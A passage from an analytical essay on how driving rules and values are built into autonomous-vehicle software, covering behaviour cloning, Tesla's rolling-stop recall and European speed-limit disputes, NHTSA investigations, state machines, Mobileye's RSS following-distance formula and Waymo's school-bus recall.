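Those experiments used far less data than a large fleet can now collect. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argue that more data helps less than people expect. In their mathematical model, 90 per cent of the training examples show a common situation in which two actions are equally correct, but each recording shows only one of them, so these examples push the network one way or the other at random. After *T* examples, the accumulated noise is proportional to √(*T*/*d*), where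 *d* is the number of dimensions in the input. A rare situation with probability *p* contributes a signal proportional to *pT*. The signal exceeds the noise only once *T* is larger than about 1/(*dp*²), so a situation that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data.

The amount of data a whole driving system would need depends on how rare situations are distributed. In the model, cutting errors a hundredfold takes 100 million times as much data if a moderate share of situations are very rare, and 10²⁰ times as much if the share is larger. Neither figure is a forecast for driving, because nobody knows the real distribution and the model is only a small artificial network. The two writers, who lead Mobileye, accept that their analysis doesn't rule out end-to-end learning.

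Their formula also suggests a partial remedy. If a developer includes a rare emergency ten times as often in training, *p* rises tenfold and the required *T* falls a hundredfold. But a network learns less from ten copies of one clip of a child running into the road than from ten different clips, and the developer still needs at least one such clip to copy.

### Mobileye's objection and the replies

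More data of the same kind would not help with stop signs, since the share of drivers who roll through would stay the same. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz object that training a network to predict the human trajectory favours the "common & incorrect" over the "rare & correct". Their examples are rolling stops, rude drivers who cut into a queue, and reckless drivers. The objection supports the product of their company, Mobileye, which uses written formulas to separate correct driving from incorrect, but it is right about raw recordings, as the result *q* = *f* shows. Developers can respond by changing the recordings, the inputs or the training that follows.

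A developer can change the recordings by keeping only those that show good driving, as Di and colleagues recommend. That works well for stop signs, because software can measure whether the car stopped. Rudeness is harder to measure. A merge that leaves 10 metres to the car behind may be rude on an open road and normal in a traffic jam, so the developer needs either people to judge the clips or a rule that accounts for traffic. Strict selection also leaves more scenarios without demonstrations.

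The developer can also add the style of driving to the network's input. Codevilla and colleagues gave their network a route command with each image, such as "take the next left", so that it could learn different actions for the same scene. Similarly, a developer could label each clip "full stop" or "rolling stop" and always set the label to "full stop" on the road. All 10,000 clips would remain useful, and the developer would not need a weight of 19,700.

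But a driving style is subtler than a left turn, and the network would still have only 50 examples of a full stop. Only one clip in 200 carries the "full stop" label, so ignoring the label would barely increase the network's training error. The developer would have to check that changing the label changes how the car drives.

Finally, the developer can train the clone further with a reward or human ratings that favour full stops over rolling ones. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz point out that developers of language models do this for the same reason. This seems the most direct reply to the objection, but it also accepts that the objection is right, because the reward or the ratings then determine what counts as correct.

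### Learning from exemplary drivers

Some philosophers would object to copying ordinary drivers. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) argue from Aristotle's virtue ethics, which focuses on character more than on rules or consequences. Aristotle held that people acquire practical wisdom through experience of particular situations and by observing those who already have it. Berberich and Diepold think machines could learn similarly, by imitating moral exemplars, and that this could solve the problem of giving machines human values, which are hard to state explicitly. The method they discuss, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the exemplar's goals instead of copying each action, but the case for choosing better demonstrators also applies to cloning.

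They illustrate the weakness of rules with a car that is still waiting at a red light after three hours. A sensible driver would realise that the light was broken, even if nobody had written an exception for it.

Berberich and Diepold admit that records of historical exemplars are too few and too remote from modern life. They suggest recording many ordinary people in test situations. They accept that these people would not always act well, but expect them to behave better when they know they are being recorded. For everyday driving, the shortage seems easy to overcome. Ten driving examiners, each driving four hours a day, would need 36 days to match the 60 days of continuous driving in *ChauffeurNet*.

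The developer still has to choose which drivers the system should imitate. For stop signs, the developer would choose drivers who stop fully, so the value would come mostly from that selection rule rather than from the recordings. The argument is more convincing for merging or passing a cyclist, where considerate driving is harder to define.

Recordings of exemplary drivers also teach a clone little about recovery, because these drivers slow down before the icy bend and so rarely skid. Ross and colleagues saw the same problem when they cloned an expert player of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, and the clone often got stuck when it was right up against one. Berberich and Diepold acknowledge that morally extreme situations are rare and suggest realistic simulation. An examiner in a simulator could label what to do in the skids that the clone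 gets into, as in DAgger.

Causal confusion is also a more philosophical problem, because for Aristotle a virtuous person acts well for the right reasons, and a recording contains only the action. An exemplary driver slows down near a school because a child might run out. The clone may learn to slow down for the painted markings outside the school, and then drive too fast past a playground that has none. Berberich and Diepold concede that a machine trained this way could not easily give reasons for its actions, especially if it used a neural network. Asking the examiners why they slowed down would help engineers test the clone where the same reason applies but the markings are missing.

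## Tesla's system: stop signs, speed limits and red lights

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) relied largely on hand-written planning code before version 12. Since then, it has used a network trained on human driving. FSD is a level 2 system, so the person in the driver's seat has to supervise it. Regulators have objected to how both designs handle traffic law.

### The rolling stop

On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent a small group of early users an update with a feature called "rolling stop". It let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second). Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop:

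- The driver had enabled the feature in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

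This is a fairly cautious version of what many drivers do, and it is still illegal where the law defines a stop as complete cessation from movement. But Tesla could state the rule as a list of conditions, so outsiders can criticise each one. The fourth, for example, mentions only moving cars, although the cars that matter at an all-way stop are often standing still, waiting their turn. Read literally, it would let the Tesla roll through in front of them unless other code prevented that. The conditions also depend on what the car detects, so it could make a rolling stop while a cyclist is hidden behind a parked van. A full stop would give her another second or so to come into view.

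Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the feature. On 20 January it decided to recall the 53,822 cars with the software, although it knew of no crashes or injuries. The remedy was an over-the-air update that disabled only that feature.

But the older design still had trouble following traffic laws. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla recalled 362,758 cars in February 2023 because FSD could behave unsafely around intersections and didn't always follow speed limits. NHTSA's examples included incomplete stops and driving straight from a turn-only lane.

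### Training a network to stop

In August 2023, Elon Musk live-streamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running an early build of FSD version 12, with Ashok Elluswamy beside him. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports Musk's claim that the car had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one sign the car slowed down, rolled over the painted line and drove on. Elluswamy said Tesla's analysis of its data showed that only 0.5 per cent of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted, but that training was either missing from this car or insufficient.

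The 0.5 per cent is Tesla's own figure, and it depends on which junctions Tesla sampled and how slow a car must be to count as stopped. But even if the true share were 20 times higher, a network that copied ordinary drivers faithfully would still roll through nine stop signs in ten. The earlier reweighting calculation shows that, at 0.5 per cent, a developer would have to count each full stop about 19,700 times as heavily as a rolling one to make the clone stop 99 per cent of the time.

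"Artificially" could mean that Tesla reweighted its clips, deleted the rolling stops or created new examples. With the older system, a regulator could discuss with Tesla the conditions for a rolling stop and have the feature switched off. With a trained network, the regulator can demand full stops but has to watch the car to check whether the training worked. In Tesla's later tests on fixed routes in European cities, safety drivers intervened at about 7 per cent of stop signs, though not necessarily because the car failed to stop.

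### Tesla's case to European regulators

FSD did not meet R171, the UN regulation on driver assistance that applies in Europe, so Tesla sought approval through Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026) explains that Article 39 allows exemptions for new technology that doesn't comply with existing rules.

Tesla's *Article 39* submission describes a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". According to the submission, good handling of traffic rules and signals emerges from this learning. Tesla argues that the network is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" because it chooses a trajectory by continuous probabilistic optimisation.

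A regulation can limit what a car does without specifying how its software decides. For example, a regulator can limit sideways acceleration because it can be measured. In a bend, it is the speed squared divided by the radius, so a car taking a 30-metre bend at 10 metres per second reaches 3.3 m/s² whether a person or a network is steering. Tesla asks to exceed R171's limits on sideways acceleration, yet it also counts how often its cars reach 3 m/s². By its own count, FSD does so 55 to 75 per cent less often than people driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

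Tesla's argument is more convincing if narrowed to the claim that no one can read the network's weights and confirm that it will always stay within a limit. That justifies more testing, or separate code that checks each trajectory, but not dropping the limit. Tesla also argues that some limits prevent safe actions. This could be true of a limit that rules out a hard swerve around a child, but Tesla has to show it for each limit.

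The submission also describes a programme called "Golden Manual", in which trained operators drove about two million miles in Europe to produce high-quality, labelled training data. Tesla therefore chose at least some of the drivers its system learns from, rather than relying only on ordinary drivers. The operators' stopping habits could be far better than those behind the 0.5 per cent figure.

Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. The company acknowledges that these comparisons are not causal estimates and don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Differences in driving conditions could have a large effect on the results. Suppose that FSD and human drivers are equally safe, with one crash per million miles in easy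 conditions and four in hard ones. If 90 per cent of FSD miles are easy but only half of manual miles are, FSD has 1.3 crashes per million miles and manual driving has 2.5. FSD then appears 48 per cent safer because more of its miles are driven in easy conditions.

The figures also measure the software together with a supervising driver, who prevents some of its crashes. Even a perfect comparison of collisions would be weak evidence of whether the car holds a particular driving value. For example, Tesla knew of no collision caused by the rolling stop.

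### What "drive with the traffic" means

Tesla's fifth exemption request would let FSD exceed the detected speed limit "in certain cases" to match the surrounding traffic. A function called "vision max speed" raises the car's maximum speed above the limit the system has determined. The software therefore has an explicit maximum speed and an explicit way to raise it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system is incompatible with rules.

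As evidence, Tesla took 708 random samples from its European engineering fleet. In each one, the function had raised the maximum speed, the car was already above the detected limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction. Tesla excluded samples in which the car's speed or the median speed of the surrounding traffic was below 25 km/h, leaving 680. The car exceeded the median speed of the surrounding vehicles in 12 of these, and was never faster than the fastest one.

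Tesla concludes that the function corrects wrongly detected speed limits without causing excessive speeding. But none of the selection criteria required the detected limit to be wrong. In a 30 km/h zone where everyone drives at 45, a Tesla doing 45 would count as a success. Tesla also selected only moments when FSD was speeding, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often FSD speeds. The sample also leaves out empty roads.

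Even the comparison with traffic is weaker than it looks, because a car close behind another can't go faster for long without hitting it. And if only one other vehicle is nearby, its speed is both the median and the maximum, so following one speeding driver counts as matching the traffic.

"Drive with the traffic" could simply be a way to correct errors in the detected speed limit. If a car on a motorway misreads a sign on a slip road as a 30 km/h limit, braking to 30 would be dangerous, and the speed of the other cars is good evidence that the reading is wrong. The Finnish regulator, Traficom, describes the function as adapting to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. An engineer could specify this by letting the car exceed the detected limit only when confidence in it is low. A tester could then check that the car never speeds on clearly signed roads.

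The phrase can also express courtesy to the drivers behind, or the belief that similar speeds prevent collisions. Those values apply even when the system has identified the speed limit, and they can conflict with the safety of people outside the car. Suppose a child steps out 13 metres ahead, and the car starts braking at 8 m/s² after one second. At 30 km/h it stops just in time, but at 45 km/h it travels 12.5 metres before the brakes come on and hits the child at about 44 km/h.

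Matching traffic also gives up one benefit of obeying the speed limit. On a street with one lane in each direction, a car that keeps to a 30 km/h limit holds everyone behind it to 30 as well.

This function takes its standard from nearby drivers, as behaviour cloning does from recorded ones. The same reasoning would justify rolling through a stop sign, since a car that stops fully may surprise or annoy the driver behind. Tesla withdrew rolling stops in the United States while asking European regulators to accept a similar compromise on speed.

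### Decisions on speed in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026, according to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026). RDW says it examined and tested the system for more than a year and a half on its test track and on public roads. It also says the driver remains responsible. Other EU countries can recognise the Dutch approval, but EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population.

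Speed became a major obstacle. Drivers could set a margin of up to 50 per cent above the limit, in addition to using the function that follows traffic. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* reports that this margin permitted 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and 150 km/h on a road with a limit of 100. Lambert's (2026) *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* reports that a Belgian safety group found FSD speeding in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones it tested in Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. That average is just below the 45 km/h the margin allowed, but a car could also reach it by following other traffic.

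The European Transport Safety Council called on the EU to reject two of FSD's speed functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). Sweden had already asked in June for the removal of the option to set a speed above the limit (Playtech, *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită*, 2026). Countries that had approved FSD replied that drivers remain responsible for obeying traffic law (CNA, *EU vote on Tesla's supervised self-driving system pushed back*).

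That is true of a level 2 car, but it doesn't settle whether the manufacturer should offer an illegal setting. The rolling stop was also optional, and the driver who enabled it was responsible for the car, but Tesla still recalled it.

Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that on 6 October, Germany's transport minister announced an agreement with Tesla to cap the margin at 10 per cent and promised to push for rapid approval across Europe. Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026) reports that RDW approved the cap on 3 November, at Tesla's request. The margin now returns to zero every time the car starts, and other speed functions are off by default. RDW did not specify which functions, so it isn't clear whether the one that follows traffic is among them. The system's European name also changed to Tesla Assisted Driving.

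With the driver's margin, the car can now go no faster than 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. This still permits speeding, but the rule is much stricter than before. Regulators obtained it by having Tesla change a written setting, although Tesla had called the system incompatible with rules-based regulation.

RDW's safety record for the system is encouraging but limited. *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 24 million kilometres without a relevant incident by June. By a standard statistical rule, zero incidents over that distance is compatible with a true rate of up to one in eight million kilometres. An incident count can also miss speeding, since a car doing 45 in a 30 zone may cause no incident until someone steps into the road. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that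 Tesla asked for the safety file behind the approval to stay sealed, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the case in full.

By November, nine countries had recognised the Dutch approval. The EU-wide decision was still open on 1 December 2026, when ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

In the United States, a similar question has arisen about Tesla's robotaxis, for which the company can't point so easily to a supervising driver. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that the vehicles speed near schools. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage. On 9 October, NHTSA began evaluating whether to grant the petition, and it has not yet made a finding on the allegation.

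### Red lights and opposing lanes

Kothari reports that Musk had to intervene during the 2023 live stream when the car almost ran a red light. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2,882,566 vehicles. The agency had identified 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths.

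Eighteen complaints and one media report allege that cars didn't stop fully at red lights, didn't stay stopped or didn't identify the signal correctly. In six further reports, from a federal crash-reporting scheme, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and crashed. Other reports allege that cars crossed double yellow lines into opposing lanes or tried to turn into a road despite wrong-way signs. In some, cars drove straight on from turn-only lanes, a fault NHTSA had described in 2023, before version 12 reached general users.

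These reports don't establish that imitation caused the violations. The investigation covers software labelled "Beta" as well as "Supervised", so some incidents may involve the older design. Tesla may also train its network by other methods, such as rewards in simulation. Imitating ordinary drivers is also a weaker explanation for red-light violations than for rolling stops, because few people knowingly drive straight through a red light.

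Several other causes are plausible. The car may have misread the signal, or read one meant for another lane. It may also have learned the wrong cue for moving off. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely and then moved off while the light was still red. Recordings of American driving contain many lawful examples of this, because drivers in most places may turn right on red after stopping. A network that hadn't learned that this applies only to certain turns might also move off when going straight. This would be a failure of imitation, but we can't tell from the reports whether the cause was this or a sensing error.

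Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the layout or the position of the signals mattered. NHTSA says Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but that doesn't show whether the car handles similar junctions correctly.

Reports had risen to 80 by 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The number of reports can't be used to calculate a violation rate, because many drivers never report their car running a red light. NHTSA asks for a timeline of each alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state what signals and markings the system detected, whether it detected them correctly, whether they conflicted with its map, and what the car planned to do. If the system correctly identified a red light and still planned to cross, the fault lies in planning. If it mistook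 the red light for green, the car may have applied the right value to the wrong state.

The request also covers whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time, a particular focus of the investigation. Even an attentive driver has little reason to expect a car that has stopped properly at a red light to move off.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but the company repeatedly asked for more time (Electrek, 2026). NHTSA granted another partial extension on 20 March (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). The investigation appears to have remained a preliminary evaluation through November 2026, without a recall. A separate investigation moved beyond preliminary evaluation in March (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). It concerns whether FSD detects that poor visibility has degraded its performance and warns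 the driver.

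## State machines: writing the rule and its exceptions

Tesla's rolling stop depended on a list of seven conditions that anyone could read. A state machine sets out a whole drive in similarly readable rules. The car is always in exactly one mode, such as "approach" or "wait", and each mode has its own instructions for steering, braking and accelerating. Engineers call a change of mode a transition and the written condition for it a guard.

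### A machine for one stop sign

A state machine for the stop-sign specification given earlier needs four modes besides ordinary driving. The 60 metres and six seconds used here are illustrative.

| Mode | What the car does | Guard for leaving the mode | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Follows the road | A stop sign for this road is within 60 metres | Approach |
| Approach | Brakes to reach zero speed just before the line | Speed is below 0.1 m/s and the front is no more than 2 metres behind the line | Stop |
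| Stop | Holds the brakes and runs a timer | The timer has reached one second | Wait |
| Wait | Holds the brakes | No car that arrived earlier is still waiting, nobody on foot or on a bicycle is in the car's path, and the software predicts that nothing will cross that path within six seconds | Cross |
| Cross | Drives through the junction | The rear of the car has left the junction | Drive |

In the Approach, Stop and Wait states, the planner rejects every trajectory that would carry the front of the car over the line. If the car creeps forward during Stop, the timer resets. A car third in a queue stays in Approach because its front is still too far behind the line.

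Someone who has never written software can read this table and object to a line in it. For example, the guard on Wait gives earlier arrivals their turn only if they are cars, so a cyclist who reached the junction first might lose her turn.

The table also supports a short proof that the car never crosses the line without stopping. Once the car has entered Approach, the planner lets its front cross the line only in Cross. The car can enter Cross only from Wait, and it can enter Wait only from Stop, after making the required stop by staying below 0.1 metres per second for a full second. It then holds its brakes until it enters Cross.

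The proof assumes that the car detects the sign in time, measures its speed and position correctly, and has working brakes. An engineer can change the length of the pause without invalidating the proof or affecting how the car drives on motorways.

A car that has been proven never to cross too early may still never cross. When cars arrive together at an all-way stop, the usual American rule is to give way to the car on the right. If four cars arrive at once, each has another on its right, and none may go. Human drivers solve this with a wave or by edging forward. An engineer has to write a guard for this case, such as "after five seconds without movement, edge forward at walking pace". If all four cars run the same software, they will edge forward together, so the delay should be random.

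Teams wrote machines of this kind for the Urban Challenge, a 2007 race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Driverless cars had to obey traffic law on the streets of a closed air base in California. Stanford's car, Junior, came second with a state machine of about a dozen modes, including ones for waiting at a stop sign, crossing a junction, and holding back when another car went out of turn. Other modes let Junior disregard some traffic rules when it was stuck.

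A mode like that keeps a car from freezing when something happens that nobody planned for. But it can invalidate the proof about stop signs if it lets the car cross the line without passing through Stop. The race was also an easier test of written rules than public roads would be, because DARPA gave the teams a file with the locations of the stop signs, and the course had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

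### A hidden sign, a police officer and 1,024 combinations

On an ordinary street, a branch may hide the sign. The car then stays in Drive and goes through the junction at full speed, although every guard has worked as written. A map of sign locations helps. If the camera misses one sign in 1,000, the map lacks one in 1,000, and the errors are independent, the car will miss one in a million. But the errors can be related. A temporary sign at roadworks is unlikely to be on the map, and a parked van can easily hide it from the camera.

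A police officer directing traffic is a different problem because the table has no row for her. If she stands in the middle of the junction and waves the car on, the guard on Wait counts her as a pedestrian in the car's path, so the car stays put until she leaves. If she holds up her hand from the kerb, the guard may let the car cross against her order.

The engineer can write the missing rule by adding one mode, Directed, which the car can enter from any other mode when an officer is signalling to it. The guard, or condition for entering the mode, is harder to write because the software must distinguish an officer from a builder in a similar jacket, and a wave meant for this car from one meant for the next lane. Nobody knows how to write that as a condition on pixels, so a trained network has to make the distinction. The motoring site Driving.co.uk reports in *TikTok user @johnnyromano3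 captures moment Waymo robotaxi is confused by traffic cop* that Waymo uses machine learning to teach its cars police hand signals.

A written rule with a learned guard is still easy to read, but the car follows it only as reliably as the network recognises the officer. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Austin has logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including some in which cars ignored directions from police. The count doesn't show whether those cars lacked a rule or failed to recognise the signal.

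Each exception that depends on a new yes-or-no condition also doubles the number of combinations a rule must cover. If the right action at a junction depends on ten conditions, such as whether an officer is directing traffic, an ambulance is behind, the road is icy or a school bus is loading, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each would need about 85 hours for ten conditions and more than 87,000 hours for twenty.

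A team doesn't need a separate guard for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten conditions, because one guard can cover many of them. "Stay while a child is in the path" covers half. But guards can conflict. If an ambulance is behind the car and a school bus is loading in front, one guard requires the car to make way and another requires it to stay. A team can check all 45 pairs of conditions by hand, although some conflicts appear only when three or more conditions hold together.

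A computer can search all 1,024 combinations for conflicts and dead ends almost instantly, but people still have to decide what the car should do in each one, perhaps by ranking the rules. The search also cannot find conditions that people did not think to include.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

"Keep a safe distance" needs a formula rather than a yes-or-no condition. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed one as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of written rules from Mobileye. No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since on a busy motorway a neighbouring car can always swerve into it, so RSS aims to guarantee that the car never causes one.

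The model formalises four pieces of common sense. A driver should keep a safe distance from the car in front, leave room for cars alongside, treat right of way as something others give and not something to take, and be careful where a parked car might hide a child. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum following distance is:

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*₁) − *v*₂² / (2*b*₂)

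If the result is negative, *d* is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

- *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car, and *v*₂ is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake.
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- *b*₁ is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- *b*₂ is the hardest braking it should expect from the front car.

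The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Because the rear car brakes more gently than the front one, the gap is smallest either at the start or after both have stopped, so the proof only has to cover those two moments.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and can accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, while the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car can then cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second before it brakes. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres, so the minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs only 36.75 metres, and the minimum distance falls to 22 metres.

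The physics is the same in both cases, so the value judgement is the choice of 4 or 6 m/s². With cars 5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,590 cars an hour at the longer distance and 2,670 at the shorter one. The shorter distance also leaves less room for overestimating the brakes. If the car keeps 22 metres but worn tyres limit its braking to 4 m/s², it can hit the stopped car in front at about 44 km/h.

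The figure for the front car is also a choice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that such limits describe reasonable behaviour, not what is physically possible. If the front car hits a broken-down lorry and stops dead, the car behind needs about 65 metres to stop. A car that kept 40 metres and braked as required would hit it, and its passengers could be hurt, but under RSS it would not be responsible. This may be a fair way to assign blame.

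They want regulation to set these numbers, with different values for robotic and human drivers and for wet or icy roads. That seems right, because if a company can choose the numbers itself, its guarantee that the car will never cause an accident depends on the company's own definition of causing one.

RSS also prescribes what to do once the gap becomes too short. The rear car may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, and then has to brake by at least *b*₁ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If both cars respond properly, they can't collide. This works like a state machine with two modes and the formula as the condition for switching between them. The same check can be applied on top of a learned planner.

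Such a proof is attractive because it doesn't depend on mileage. By the paper's estimate, developers would need about a billion hours of driving to demonstrate a sufficiently low death rate, and would have to start again after every software change. But the proof covers only planning, and the paper treats sensing errors separately. If the sensors overestimate the distance to the car in front by 10 metres, the autonomous car will keep a gap of 30 metres when the formula requires 40.

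### Waymo's school-bus recall

CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) notes that all 50 US states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The rule looks ideal for a state machine, in which the car stops and waits until the lights are off and the arm is retracted.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed near children who were getting off, and then passed the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

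Waymo explained the cause of such incidents in a filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features designed to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, but a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system could classify a car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could move off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

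Waymo did not disclose in the filing whether these features are written rules or learned behaviour. If they were written, the guard for leaving Wait might have been "the bus's signals are off, or the car is impeding a priority vehicle". The second condition is useful because someone could die if a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, but it also lets the car leave while children are boarding. This happened under the new prediction method but, according to Waymo, not under the old one.

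Engineers can edit one guard without touching the others, but the written rule still depends on other software. That software supplies the guard's inputs, so changing it can change how the car behaves even when the rule stays the same. Engineers therefore have to retest the rule after updates that leave it unchanged.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a fix on every recalled vehicle between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer puts making way for other vehicles ahead of staying still for a school bus with active signals. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

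Violations continued after the fix. The Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began its own inquiry in January 2026, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a loading school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

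The rule may have been fine here, because the car would have been right to proceed if the human assistant's answer had been correct. The wrong answer put a false fact into the state. Waymo could make the guard stricter, so that the car stays if either its own sensors or the assistant reports active signals. The car would then sometimes wait behind an empty parked bus because of a reflection. Waymo's cars may also have had wider trouble recognising the signals, since the company told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

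The district had asked Waymo for a much cruder rule, which was to suspend service in the mornings and afternoons when children use the buses, but Waymo refused. The guard for that rule needs only a clock and a school calendar, which are far more reliable than a judgement about flashing lights, but the rule would also have stopped many harmless trips.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo, defending its decision, believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. This could well be true, as five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But the law on school buses is a prohibition, so a car that breaks it less often than other drivers still doesn't comply.

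In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria the car or a remote assistant uses to decide that the car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. It was effectively asking for the guard conditions. NHTSA also asked Waymo to explain the car's decision in each potential violation and to list every relevant design change since March 2020.

The NTSB later added a violation on 25 March 2026 to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). In July, Waymo filed a recall for a different problem, in which its cars could enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both. The school-bus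 incidents involved the same two kinds of error, a wrong priority between rules and a wrong description of the scene.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the school-bus fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

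The fix may have partly worked even if most of the violations came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and violations continued for about four months afterwards. If there were 12 violations in the first period and 14 in the second, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen from 6 to 3.5.

The August release may not explain all the earlier cases either. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any before the release must have had another cause. Outsiders can't calculate the rates, because NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

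## Choosing a path by limits, costs and ranked rules

A state machine can determine that a car may now cross a junction, but it usually doesn't specify how fast the car should go or how much room to leave a cyclist on the far side. A planner makes those choices by using an explicit description of the scene to compare many possible trajectories.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes one such planner. It generates candidate trajectories, and a neural network predicts where other road users will go. The planner then estimates the risk each trajectory poses to each person, sorts the trajectories by whether they are acceptable, and calculates a cost for those in the best available group. The car follows the lowest-cost trajectory for one time step, then the planner starts again.

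The cost is a weighted sum of penalties. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a simple version for keeping a car on its path:

cost = *C*₁ Σ *e*(*i*)² + *C*₂ Σ |δ(*j* + 1) − δ(*j*)|

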